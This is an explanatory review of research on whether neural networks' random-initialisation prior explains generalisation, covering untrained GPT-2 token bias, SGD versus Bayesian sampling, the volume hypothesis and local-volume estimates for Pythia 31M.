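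Greedy decoding is part of the reason an untrained GPT-2 repeats tokens. The untrained model assigns almost the same probability to every token. A rough calculation at its usual initial scale gives the most probable of about 50,000 tokens a probability of only 0.02%, so sampling would rarely produce that token twice in 100 tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so one token fills the whole sequence if it stays even slightly more probable than the others. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports that repetition also tends to persist once it begins in trained models, especially with greedy decoding.

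But greedy decoding can't be the only cause. The input grows with every step, so no context occurs twice. If the most likely token changed unpredictably from one context to the next, about nine in ten sequences of 100 tokens would contain no repeats. Something must therefore keep the most likely token the same or bring earlier tokens back.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) identified one such mechanism in *Transformers Are Born Biased*. They gave untrained models 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded the most probable next token for each. By chance, any given token should be the top prediction for about 0.002% of sequences. In a small GPT-2 variant, the most common top prediction accounted for 2.6% to 6.75% of sequences, and in a variant with 1.2 billion parameters, for up to 10.2%. The most common token varied with the random initial weights.

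The cause is the asymmetry of the activation function. A ReLU's outputs are never negative, so even unrelated inputs give outputs that point partly in the same direction. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified feedforward layer, the expected cosine similarity between two such outputs is 1/π, or about 0.32, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. With tanh, whose positive and negative outputs balance, the expected similarity is 0.

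Attention then strengthens the effect. Before training, the attention weights are nearly equal, so attention takes a plain average over the earlier positions. Averaging keeps the part that all positions share and cancels the parts that differ. For a sequence of T tokens, the similarity rises from 1/π to

T / (T + π − 1),

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. In a complete 12-block model the similarity between outputs for different inputs was 0.46, compared with 0.25 without attention and almost exactly 0 with attention alone. Teney and colleagues had suggested that attention pushes complexity up, because it multiplies signals together. In an untrained model it seems to do very little multiplying.

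This mechanism may also explain why the choice of activation function mattered in the GPT-2 experiment. Tanh, sine and SELU, which made the sequences more complex, have the most negative outputs. The functions that gave simple sequences at the standard scale, including the always positive Gaussian, have mostly positive outputs. A shared direction, and so a favourite token, should be strongest in this second group. Favourite tokens could therefore produce the same ordering, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 inherits a preference for smooth functions.

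GPT-2 also has a direct path from the input token to the output. It represents each token i by a list of numbers e_i, called its embedding, and residual connections carry this embedding through all the blocks. At the end, the model scores each candidate token j by multiplying the final signal with e_j. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings at both ends, a practice called weight tying, so apart from an overall scaling

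score of j = e_j · e_i + e_j · (everything the blocks and the position signal added).

The first term is large when j = i and close to zero otherwise, because random embeddings are nearly perpendicular. The token that the model has just read therefore starts with a higher score than the others. A GPT-2 with no blocks would repeat the last token of its prompt forever. In a full model, the blocks may add enough to outweigh this advantage. Separate input and output embeddings would remove it, but neither Teney and colleagues nor Goldblum and colleagues report a test with them.

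A favourite token can also produce the pattern in the ten-symbol experiment. Suppose that each random network behaves like a biased coin that gives 1 with a fixed probability, whatever came before, and that this probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. As in the simplified example of ten correlated images, the probability is then about 9% for 0000000000 and 0.04% for any sequence with five 1s, including 0101010101. The next symbol of a constant sequence can even be predicted, because a run of 0s is evidence that the coin favours 0. Alternating sequences, however, are no more likely than other balanced ones. Comparing the two would therefore show whether GPT-2 favours patterns beyond simple imbalance, but Goldblum and colleagues group the sequences only by complexity.

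Generated sequences also reveal only a small part of a model's function. This seems to matter, because Li and colleagues found that even the most favoured token came first for only about a tenth of the prompts. The function from prompts to preferred tokens is therefore far from constant, and nobody has measured how long a description it needs. The results on binary strings are better evidence about functions because they cover a network's answers to many inputs, but those networks have only a single yes-or-no output.

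The results may not carry over to newer language models. Li and colleagues also tested a small model built like LLaMA-2, a 2023 language model from Meta with gated feedforward layers and a simpler form of normalisation. The token it most often ranked first came top in only 6 to 9 of 10,000 sequences. This preference was barely distinguishable from chance, although they describe it as consistent across architectures. The weak result fits the finding that gating raises complexity, but the model also differs from GPT-2 in other ways.

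The direct path also depends on whether a model ties its input and output embeddings. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) notes that the Qwen3 family ties them in its smaller models and separates them in the larger ones. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3-Base and OLMo-2 among models with separate embeddings. Models with separate embeddings have no built-in advantage for the last token, so a greedy sequence from an untrained one might be much less repetitive.

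Embeddings also complicate claims about simplicity in language models. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) points out that the embedding layer can apply an arbitrarily complex mapping before the input reaches the rest of the network. The network may then compute a function that is simple in terms of the embeddings but complicated in terms of the tokens. The paper cites an experiment in which a transformer learned complex tasks even though researchers trained only its embeddings and left its other weights random.

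### The preference in trained GPT-3

Goldblum and colleagues report a more striking result for GPT-3 models, but these were already trained. They generated number sequences from short formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it, and added up the log-probabilities GPT-3 assigned to its first 30 digits.

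The average probability of a sequence fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did. Repetition can't explain this as easily, because a sequence such as 0, 3, 8, 15 never repeats.

But the experiment doesn't measure a prior over functions. Each version of GPT-3 is a single network trained on an enormous amount of text, in which simple number sequences are presumably much more common than complicated ones. It could have learned the preference entirely from that text. Finding the same preference in untrained transformers wouldn't settle where GPT-3's came from either. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* points out that such findings don't show that training preserves the initial bias.

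In the test with sequences of length 100, training lowered the average complexity of GPT-2's sequences from 98.00 to 60.81 for the smallest model and from 98.00 to 46.34 for the largest. Before training, the average complexity differed from that of uniformly random sequences by only 0.36, about a hundredth of the difference for the smallest model after training.

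## Do trained networks behave like random networks that fit the data?

The prior P(f) can explain how trained networks generalise only if training favours roughly the same functions as the prior. Researchers have tested this by comparing SGD-trained networks with random networks that happen to fit the same data.

### Two ways to reach a function

The simplest way to find a random network that fits is guess and check. One draws parameters at random, tests the network on the training set S, and starts again unless it gets every example right. The probability of stopping at a function f that fits the data is

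P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is again the total prior probability of all functions that fit. Suppose that only three functions fit, with prior probabilities of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. P(S) is then 0.01, so guess and check takes 100 draws on average and ends at these functions 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The B stands for Bayes, because Bayes' rule gives the same result.

P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD ends at f when it starts from random parameters. It depends on how many starting points lead to f, whereas P_B(f|S) depends on how much of the parameter space computes f, so the two can differ.

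In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues give an informal reason to expect rough agreement. If one function has 10^20 times the volume of another, SGD would have to favour the smaller one by a similar factor to make the two equally likely. Ordinary preferences of the training method would hardly matter in that case, but they would matter much more among functions with similar volumes. The team draws a parallel with biology, where the RNA shapes that have evolved are roughly the ones that random sequences produce most often.

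### Comparing SGD with Bayesian sampling

The team tested this on four two-class tasks. On three of them, the average errors on the test examples were as follows, with figures for the Bayesian samples where the team reports them:

| Task | Network | Training examples | Error after training | Error of Bayesian samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits (MNIST) | Fully connected, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 10,000 | 1.88% | 1.61% |
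| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDb) | LSTM | 45,000 | 4.28% | – |
| Radar-style measurements of the ionosphere | Fully connected, 3 layers of 256 units | 301 | 4.59% | 5.41% |

The remaining task was to separate two groups of clothing from fashion-MNIST with fully connected and convolutional networks. Across the experiments, the optimizers were SGD and four of its variants: Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop.

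To estimate P_SGD(f|S), they trained between 10^4 and 10^6 networks from different random starting points, usually stopping each one as soon as it fitted the training set, and counted how often each labelling of the test set appeared. For P_B(f|S) they used the Gaussian-process approximation, with a method that depended on the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). With squared error, training pushes the output towards 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The Gaussian process then has an exact posterior, so they could sample labellings from it directly. With cross-entropy, a more common loss for classification, they took the labellings that training had produced and estimated their probabilities by expectation propagation.

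SGD and Bayesian sampling agreed most closely on the digits with squared error. Of the 2^100 possible labellings of the 100 test images, the same few tens accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Their probabilities under the two typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 labellings that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples.

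The large number of possible labellings makes this match look more remarkable than it is. The team found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a labelling is close to the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. If about five images are ambiguous and the rest are easy, nearly all of the probability falls on the 2^5 = 32 labellings of those five. The two methods would then match if the same few images were hard for both, and to a similar degree. Two accurate classifiers might share those hard images for reasons unrelated to the prior.

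Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that a method will match SGD as well as the Bayesian samples did. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximates gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of the other two methods, but the labellings it produced in ten million samples covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs.

The squared-error test is also stricter than guess and check about outputs on the training images. Its posterior favours networks whose outputs are close to 1 or −1, while guess and check accepts any output with the right sign. The cross-entropy tests require only the right sign, and in those tests the two probabilities still correlated strongly but matched less exactly. Mingard and colleagues think that errors in expectation propagation may be responsible, although a real difference between SGD and guess and check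 could produce the same mismatch. These tests also started from labellings that training had found, so they couldn't reveal labellings that are common among random networks but that training misses.

### Where the agreement weakens

Some training choices change the result without changing the prior. When Mingard and colleagues trained the digit classifier with Adam and cross-entropy, the average error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate lowered the error for the larger batches to 2.14%. With squared error, larger batches gave better results instead. They regard these as second-order effects, because all the trained networks still generalised far better than a typical function that fits the data.

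Some changes to the architecture affected a labelling's probability under both the prior and training. In a convolutional network, adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, made the best labelling found more probable under both, as one would expect if training follows the prior.

The trained networks and the Bayesian samples disagreed most when the team randomised 20% of the training labels for the digits. The average error on 50 test images was then 5.8% for the Bayesian samples and 13.4% for the trained networks. Training found the labellings that made up 99.3% of the Bayesian samples, but 75.7% of the training runs ended at labellings that never appeared in those samples.

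This fits the informal argument about volumes. Random labels make the posterior less concentrated, so the training method's biases have more influence. It also suggests that the close match on digits may not carry over to harder tasks. Mingard and colleagues note that the optimiser may have a larger effect on tasks where errors are more common.

The two probabilities also agreed much more closely as the training set of digit images grew from 1,000 to 20,000.

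### The dispute over guess and check

All of these Bayesian estimates describe an infinitely wide network. Guess and check samples the actual finite network, but it needs about 1/P(S) draws to find each one that fits. If a network were equally likely to give any two-class labelling, fitting 16 images would take about 65,000 draws and fitting 32 would take about 4.3 billion. Valle Pérez and colleagues' estimate of P(S) for a fully connected network on 10,000 MNIST images implies about 10^800 draws.

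In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tried guess and check on very small training sets. They also tried pattern search, which changes the parameters and keeps improvements without calculating gradients. Both methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They concluded that good generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the optimiser. They explain this with the volume hypothesis, which states that parameters that generalise well fill most of the space of parameters that fit the training data.

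In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced much of this similarity to the initial weights Chiang and colleagues had used for SGD. They trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell 0 from 7 using 16 MNIST images. With initial weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier work, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess and check reached 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales each layer's random weights to suit its size, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed.

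Multiplying a ReLU network's weights by a positive number changes the size of its outputs but not their signs. Guess and check depends only on the signs, so the scale doesn't affect it, but cross-entropy also depends on the size. If the weights are large, the loss is close to zero almost as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, so the gradients are tiny and SGD practically stops. With smaller weights, SGD keeps improving the network after the first perfect fit, which increases the margins, the distances from the training images to the boundary between the classes.

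Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted all the training images, yet SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case. Larger margins probably explain part of this improvement, but they can't explain all of it. After a single pass through the data, SGD networks had margins comparable to those of the random networks and still did better on the test images.

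Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of three kinds of network, testing them on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but width made little difference to generalisation with guess and check or to the probability of fitting the data by chance. Deeper networks generalised worse with guess and check, and either worse or about the same with SGD. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks often do well with more data.

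Chiang and colleagues reported that greater width also helps random networks. They compared networks of different widths at the same loss, after dividing the outputs by a number based on the size of the weights. Peleg and Hein show that this number is a poor guide to how steeply the output changes with the input, especially when widths differ. When they divided by an estimate of the steepest slope instead, the trend with width reversed. The average test accuracy of all the networks that fit the data avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the outputs are scaled.

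These experiments are good evidence that SGD adds something to the prior, but they cover only two classes and at most 32 training images. Even there, the prior accounts for much of the performance. On the digits 0 and 7, random networks achieved about 70% of SGD's improvement over the 50% accuracy expected from guessing between two equally common classes.

### Evidence from larger training sets

Researchers have used molecular simulation methods to study larger training sets. They treat the network's parameters like the positions of particles and the training loss like energy. A state is a given combination of training loss and test accuracy, and its entropy is the logarithm of the volume of parameter space with that combination. A random search would be likely to find a high-entropy state.

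*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied this idea to a very small network. Its typical state with a perfect training score had much higher test accuracy than networks trained in the usual way, and the advantage of typical states came with higher accuracy in deeper networks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to four tasks in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026). Typical states with a low training loss generally performed better than the states that SGD and similar methods reached. This supports a strong form of the volume hypothesis, in which random solutions are better than trained ones rather than just comparable.

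The advantage was larger in narrow networks. According to the 2025 preprint, it faded when the width reached 1,000. The training sets were larger than Peleg and Hein's but still small. One experiment used 250 MNIST images and a network with 362 parameters, which has little of the excess capacity that makes generalisation puzzling. Another used 2,500 CIFAR-10 images.

SGD can also do worse than a typical solution for task-specific reasons. Some networks fit their training data early but generalise only after much more training, a delay known as grokking. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as a disordered glass. Gradient-based training can trap the network in a state that fits the data but generalises worse than most others that fit, in which case the prior favours better solutions than those training first reaches.

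### When should random solutions generalise?

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a condition under which guess and check works well. They assume that a small "teacher" network gives the correct label for every input, while guess and check draws a larger "student" network. Let p be the probability that a random student agrees with the teacher on all inputs. To get an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have more than

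[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

training examples. The reasoning resembles the error bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues. Guess and check tries at most about 1/p networks before it finds a copy of the teacher, and a modest number of examples is enough to rule out all the inaccurate ones among them.

The main result is that p can be fairly large even when the student is huge. A student can copy a teacher with one hidden layer by giving some of its hidden units the teacher's weights and setting the other hidden units' output weights to zero. Those other units' input weights then have no effect, so they can take any value.

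For example, suppose the networks have 784 inputs, the teacher has 10 hidden units, the student has 1,000, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Without bias terms, the student has 785,000 weights. To copy the teacher, it needs particular values for only 7,840 input weights and 1,000 output weights, so p is at least 3^(−8,840). For an error below 10%, the theorem requires about 97,000 examples. A bound that counted all the student's weights would require about 8.6 million. Each further hidden unit adds 785 weights to the student, but only one of them must take a particular value.

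A uniform choice of weights can strongly favour simple functions, here meaning those that a small network can compute, because they leave more of the student's weights free. The theorem requires zero to be a possible weight or, when weights are continuous, a corresponding assumption about margins. It also assumes that a small teacher exists, which depends on the task. It shows that random solutions generalise given enough examples, but not that they generalise as well as those found by SGD.

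Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that whether trained networks behave like random networks that fit the data can depend on the network's shape. They studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the network multiplies several tables of weights together to reproduce an unknown table. The training data are combinations of the unknown table's entries, and the test is whether the network recovers the information those combinations leave out. This is possible when the unknown table has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all its rows. In a table of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row, so if the first row is 1, 2 and the second row begins with 3, the second row's other entry must be 6.

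Guess and check provably gets worse as the factorisation gets wider, if the activation function gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, as tanh does. In the limit of infinite width, its chance of generalising is no better than that of a random network that has never seen the data. This is because the entries of the random table become independent as the width grows, so the known entries give no information about the unknown ones. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent generalises well in a two-layer factorisation with no activation function. Gradient descent is therefore provably better than guess and check in some cases.

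Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random tables is usually close to rank one. If the correct table also has rank one, nearly every random product that fits the data will be close to it. For networks with no activation function and suitably scaled random weights, Alexander and colleagues proved that the chance of failure shrinks at least as fast as 1/depth. Both trends appeared in their experiments with 5 × 5 tables and 15 measurements. Gradient descent did well at every width and depth they tried, though less well in the width experiments with Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU.

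Wide image classifiers can still learn from their training data despite the result on width. In the factorisation, each column of the table is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. These inputs share no nonzero entries, and an infinitely wide network with an activation function such as tanh gives them independent outputs. Two photographs of the digit 7 share many pixels, so their outputs are correlated and the label of one is informative about the other. This is why the infinitely wide network of Mingard and colleagues could reach an error of 1.61%. The result on depth doesn't settle whether depth helps image classifiers, since a bias towards rank one helps only when the right answer has low rank, and Peleg and Hein found that depth hurt random networks on small image tasks.

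### Counting solutions with the Wang-Landau method

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko noticed that the experiments for and against the volume hypothesis used training sets of different sizes. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, they measured how random solutions change as the training set grows from 30 to 300 to 600 images. The images came from MNIST and fashion-MNIST, with all ten classes equally represented. Even 30 images have 10^30 possible labellings, so ordinary guess and check would take far too long to find a network that fits them.

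They made the problem manageable by using networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. Their base network has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and 75,958 weights, which gives 2^75,958 possible settings of the weights. A deeper version has a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and a wider version has 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights. They aim to find how many of the settings that fit the training set reach each level of test accuracy.

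The Wang-Landau method, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy, estimates these numbers without listing the settings. Let g(A, Q) be the current estimate of the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The method starts with g equal to 1 everywhere and then repeats the following steps:

1. Flip the signs of a few weights chosen at random, typically between three and nine.
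2. Measure the new training and test accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, restore the old weights.
4. Multiply g at the current pair of accuracies by a factor, which is about 2.718 at first.

Without g, this random walk would spend nearly all its time at the most common accuracies and would never reach a perfect training score. Each time the walk visits a pair of accuracies, the multiplication in step 4 makes it less likely to return to that pair, which pushes it towards rarer ones. If one pair has a thousand times as many settings as another, the walk visits them equally often only when its estimate for the first is also a thousand times larger. Once all pairs have had roughly the same number of visits, the method replaces the factor used in step 4 with its square root and starts counting visits again.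 The estimates become more precise as this factor approaches 1.

To save time, the team considered only networks that made at most five errors on the training set and whose test accuracy fell within a range of ten percentage points around the most common value. They divided this region into overlapping parts, ran a separate walk in each, and swapped networks between neighbouring walks. Each walk in the experiments with 300 or 600 images took between 412 million and 969 million steps. The longest run lasted 645 hours, nearly four weeks.

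Among the weight settings that fit every training image, the number fell off very quickly on either side of the most common test accuracy. A randomly chosen one would therefore almost certainly have a test accuracy close to that value. The team compared this value with the test accuracy from gradient training, using BinaryConnect to adapt the training to binary weights. The table shows how many percentage points higher the accuracy was with gradient training than with random sampling. The main figures are for gradient descent on the whole training set at once, and those in brackets are for SGD on small batches.

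| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 (27.4) | 16.6 (11.7) | 13.5 (6.7) |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 (16.7) | 8.3 (6.5) | 12.6 (7.1) |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 (27.1) | 15.4 (14.9) | 11.9 (10.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 (24.6) | 14.4 (7.3) | 9.1 (8.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 (17.5) | 11.3 (6.1) | 5.4 (6.8) |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 (25.6) | 15.5 (14.9) | 11.5 (11.7) |

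The gap generally shrank as the training set grew, but it never closed. Most of the decrease came between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, full-batch gradient descent's lead grew in one of the six cases and SGD's lead grew in three. Some of these changes may be noise, because the trained networks' accuracy varied by several points between runs.

The gap between random sampling and gradient descent also depends on how it is measured. For the base network on MNIST, random solutions were 28.5% accurate with 30 training images and 75.0% with 600, while gradient descent solutions were 58.7% and 88.5% accurate. Guessing gives about 10%, so random sampling achieved 38% of gradient descent's improvement over guessing with 30 images and 83% with 600. This supports the view that the prior explains most of the generalisation once there is enough data.

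The accuracy gap on MNIST shrank partly because both methods were getting closer to 100%. Random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, and this ratio rose to 2.2 with 600. On fashion-MNIST, the ratio for the base network fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the size of the training set can reconcile the earlier results. When data are scarce, the networks that fit the data vary widely, and gradient training finds unusually good ones. With more data, the networks that fit become more alike, and the typical one gets closer to the trained one. The tighter agreement that Mingard and colleagues found with more training images is consistent with this.

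Dataset size alone can't explain the whole disagreement. Yang and colleagues found that typical solutions were better than trained ones with 250 MNIST images, whereas Pakman and colleagues found that trained networks were much better with 300. The first experiment used a network with 362 parameters and the second used networks with at least 75,958, so the number of parameters relative to the data probably matters too. Consistent with this, the advantage of typical solutions fades in wide networks.

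Extending the trend to full datasets requires further extrapolation, because 600 images are only 1% of the MNIST training set. The base network's lead shrank from 16.6 to 13.5 points when the training set doubled. If it kept shrinking by the same factor with every doubling, it would still be about 3 points with all 60,000 images, but two measurements are too few to establish such a rule. The networks also had binary weights and were tiny by modern standards, and Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate a basic effect, not to model large-scale training.

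### What the infinite-width approximation leaves out

The best evidence that SGD follows the prior comes from the Gaussian process approximation. This approximation leaves out feature learning, in which training changes the features, or quantities, that hidden layers compute from the input, such as whether part of an image contains an edge.

In the Gaussian process, the kernel measures how similarly random networks respond to two inputs, and it does not depend on the training labels. Suppose each input has 100 binary digits and only one determines the correct answer. The kernel of a fully connected network gives all 100 equal importance, so two inputs that share the relevant digit but differ in most of the others count as very different. The Gaussian process therefore needs many examples to learn the rule. A finite network can instead strengthen its connections to the relevant digit until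 its hidden layers depend very little on the rest. Inputs with the same answer then produce similar hidden-layer activations, and the network needs fewer examples to generalise.

*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis (Mingard, 2025), concludes that SGD and related methods approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, but that this approximation fails when networks learn features. Feature learning seems to have made little difference on the odd and even digits, since a method without it closely matched SGD. Handwritten digits are an easy case, because images with similar pixels usually show the same digit.

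Language models probably rely on feature learning much more. Before training, the embeddings of different tokens are nearly perpendicular, so a random model represents "cat" and "dog" as no more alike than "cat" and "Tuesday". The model has to learn from text that cats and dogs are similar. To a lesser extent, image models also have to learn that views of an object from different angles are similar, because the pixels may have little in common.

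A model's size doesn't determine how closely its training follows the prior. Larger models are also wider, but whether this brings them closer to the Gaussian process depends on how the initial weights and the learning rate change with width. Under some choices the hidden layers change less during training as the network gets wider, and under others they keep learning features even in the limit of infinite width. Mingard's thesis covers both kinds of limit.

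If feature learning matters more in large models, a close match between SGD and the Gaussian process on digits is weak evidence about them. The prior could still influence which features a model learns, but P(f)/P(S) would no longer give the probability of each outcome. Testing this directly would require many training runs from different starting points and a usable estimate of P(f), and both are out of reach for a large language model. The formula also assumes that the network fits every training example, which language models generally don't do. One alternative is to estimate the local volume around a single trained network, which is the probability mass of the nearby parameters that behave nearly as it does.

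## How probable is a trained language model under random initialisation?

The probability of a trained language model is too small to measure by sampling random networks and counting matches. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from the trained network and estimate its local volume, which is the probability that a randomly initialised network would land near the trained one and behave almost as it does. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, their estimate is about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

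### From distances to a probability

The method has four steps:

1. Fix the trained network and record its predictions on a set of held-out inputs.
2. Choose a random direction in parameter space, which says how much to change each weight relative to the others.
3. Move the weights in that direction and find the distance r at which the predictions have changed by a set amount.
4. Repeat this for many directions and combine the distances into a volume.

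The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the predicted probabilities change. The usual threshold was an average of 0.01 nats, a unit of information. Moving a yes-or-no prediction from 50% to 57% is about that large a change.

For a network with n parameters, the volume is

V = (S/n) × average of r^n,

where S is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. With two parameters, S is 2π and the formula gives π times the average of r², which is the area of a circle if r is the same in every direction.

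This ordinary volume can be infinite. In a small digit classifier, for example, some pixels were never used in the test images, so the weights attached to them could take any value without changing the predictions. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by its probability density under the distribution of initial weights, which makes the volume a probability and so always finite. In the formula, an integral of that density along each direction replaces r^n.

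### Why do a few directions matter so much?

Raising r to the power n magnifies small differences in r. With 31 million parameters, a direction that is 0.01% longer than another contributes about 10^1,346 times as much to the average. The average is therefore almost equal to its largest term, and the directions that contribute most are too rare to turn up in a random sample.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the region extends 1 unit along half of the parameters and 10 units along the other half, with a smooth elliptical boundary. Its volume equals that of a sphere of radius √10, or about 3.16. But a random direction mixes all the parameters, and because of the narrow ones it reaches the boundary at about 1.41 units. With n parameters, a sample of such directions underestimates the volume by a factor of about (3.16/1.41)^n, which is nearly 11 million orders of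 magnitude when n is 31 million.

Importance sampling reduces this error by choosing long directions more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. In the example, this means stretching each random direction tenfold along the wide parameters relative to the narrow ones. The region is a sphere in the stretched coordinates, so every direction gives the right answer.

For a real network, Scherlis and Belrose need to know which parameters can move furthest without much effect on the network. The optimiser Adam already keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient. A small average suggests that changing the parameter has little effect, so they stretch the random directions more along such parameters. This can't fully correct for wide directions that combine many parameters, because Adam stores only one such average for each parameter.

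In the smallest network, they could also use the full matrix of second derivatives, which describes combinations of parameters. Surprisingly, it hardly improved on unstretched directions, while Adam's averages helped a great deal. They suspect that the flattest directions near the trained network don't quite line up with the longest ones.

### What did the estimates show?

Scherlis and Belrose tested three networks:

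| Network | Parameters | Training data | Inputs for comparing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 4,810 | Handwritten digits | 773 images |
| ConvNeXt V2 Atto, a convolutional network | 3.4 million | CIFAR-10 | 1,024 images |
| Pythia 31M | 31 million | The Pile, a large text collection | 10,926 tokens |

Since a probability corresponds to a code length, local volume also gives a description length for the trained network. For Pythia 31M it is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter, more than twice the 16 bits per parameter used in a common file format for weights. Training may have moved many weights to values that are very improbable under the initial distribution, which would make the code inefficient. The volume estimate may also be much too low, which would make the description length too high.

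The local volume of Pythia 31M fell during training. After a rapid early drop, the decline was smooth and roughly exponential. Scherlis and Belrose had expected a decline, because a network that has learned more should take longer to describe.

Another experiment compared an ordinary ConvNeXt network with a "poisoned" one, trained to do well on the training images but badly on a separate set. Both networks fitted the training data, but the poisoned one generalised worse and had a smaller local volume. A network drawn at random would therefore be less likely to land near the poisoned network than near the ordinary one.

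For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's at around 30,000 steps, which is also when the losses on ordinary held-out images and on the separate poisoned set diverged strongly. Scherlis and Belrose think that poisoning at first only slowed learning. Local volume therefore reflects how much a network has learned as well as how it generalises, so comparisons are most informative between networks that fit the training data equally well.

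The first version of the paper, from January 2025, presented the method mainly as a way to estimate a probability. The April revision emphasises more strongly that the basic estimate is often only a lower bound. A new appendix explains that taking more samples won't necessarily help, because nearly all of them miss the same rare directions. The revision also adds measurements of the ConvNeXt networks on their training images.

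Large overestimates are very unlikely. The average of infinitely many estimates would equal the true volume, so the chance of overshooting by 100 orders of magnitude is at most 10^(−100). The figure for Pythia 31M is therefore best read as a minimum. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the true values.

### Why is local volume not P(f)?

Two networks with seven binary inputs either compute the same function or don't. A language model outputs continuous probabilities, which a random network would almost never match exactly, so networks count as the same if their outputs differ by less than a chosen threshold. The probability depends heavily on that threshold. On Pythia, the volume of parameter space that met it was roughly proportional to the threshold raised to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters. Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.001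 nats would therefore reduce the probability by about 15 million orders of magnitude.

The region can also include networks that agree with the trained one on the 10,926 tokens but behave differently on other text. It leaves out networks that behave identically but have very different weights. The method counts a network only if behaviour stays within the threshold along the whole straight line between it and the trained network.

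Missing regions can reverse a comparison. Take a network with ten hidden units in one layer. Reordering the units, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged but moves the network to another place in parameter space. Suppose that researchers find one network for function A, whose ten units are all different, and one for function B, which has five copies each of two kinds of unit:

| | Function A | Function B |
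|---|---|---|
| Local volume around the network found | 10^(−30) | 10^(−28) |
| Distinct orderings of the hidden units | 3,628,800 | 252 |
| Total volume over all orderings | 3.6 × 10^(−24) | 2.5 × 10^(−26) |

If the regions don't overlap, A is 144 times more probable than B, even though B seems 100 times more probable than A when we compare local volumes.

Counting the reorderings of a layer's units barely changes the probability estimate for a large model. A layer of 1,024 units has about 10^2,640 orderings, which is a tiny correction to a probability with 360 million zeros after the decimal point. The correction also cancels when comparing two networks with the same architecture and no duplicate units. No formula gives the number of parameter regions that produce the same behaviour by a different internal method, so that number is the bigger unknown.

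*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* avoids this problem by counting weight settings wherever they lie in weight space. This gives a total volume, but only for small networks. The paper also groups networks by accuracy, so its counts don't measure the probability of any one function.

Even the total volume of a trained model's behaviour wouldn't show whether training had followed the prior. That would also require the volumes of the other behaviours that fit the data, and nobody can list those behaviours for a language model. Any detailed behaviour of a large network has a minute probability, so we can't tell whether 1 in 10^360,000,000 is surprisingly high or low without a comparison. The poisoned network is one alternative to compare with, but the researchers constructed it, and it is an image classifier.

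Scherlis and Belrose also separate volume from the effect of training. For two regions A and B,

P(training ends in A) / P(training ends in B) = volume ratio × density ratio,

where the density ratio shows how much more strongly training concentrates networks in A than in B. The volume hypothesis requires the volume ratio to have the greater influence among regions with low training loss. They measured only volumes, so their results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't test it fully.

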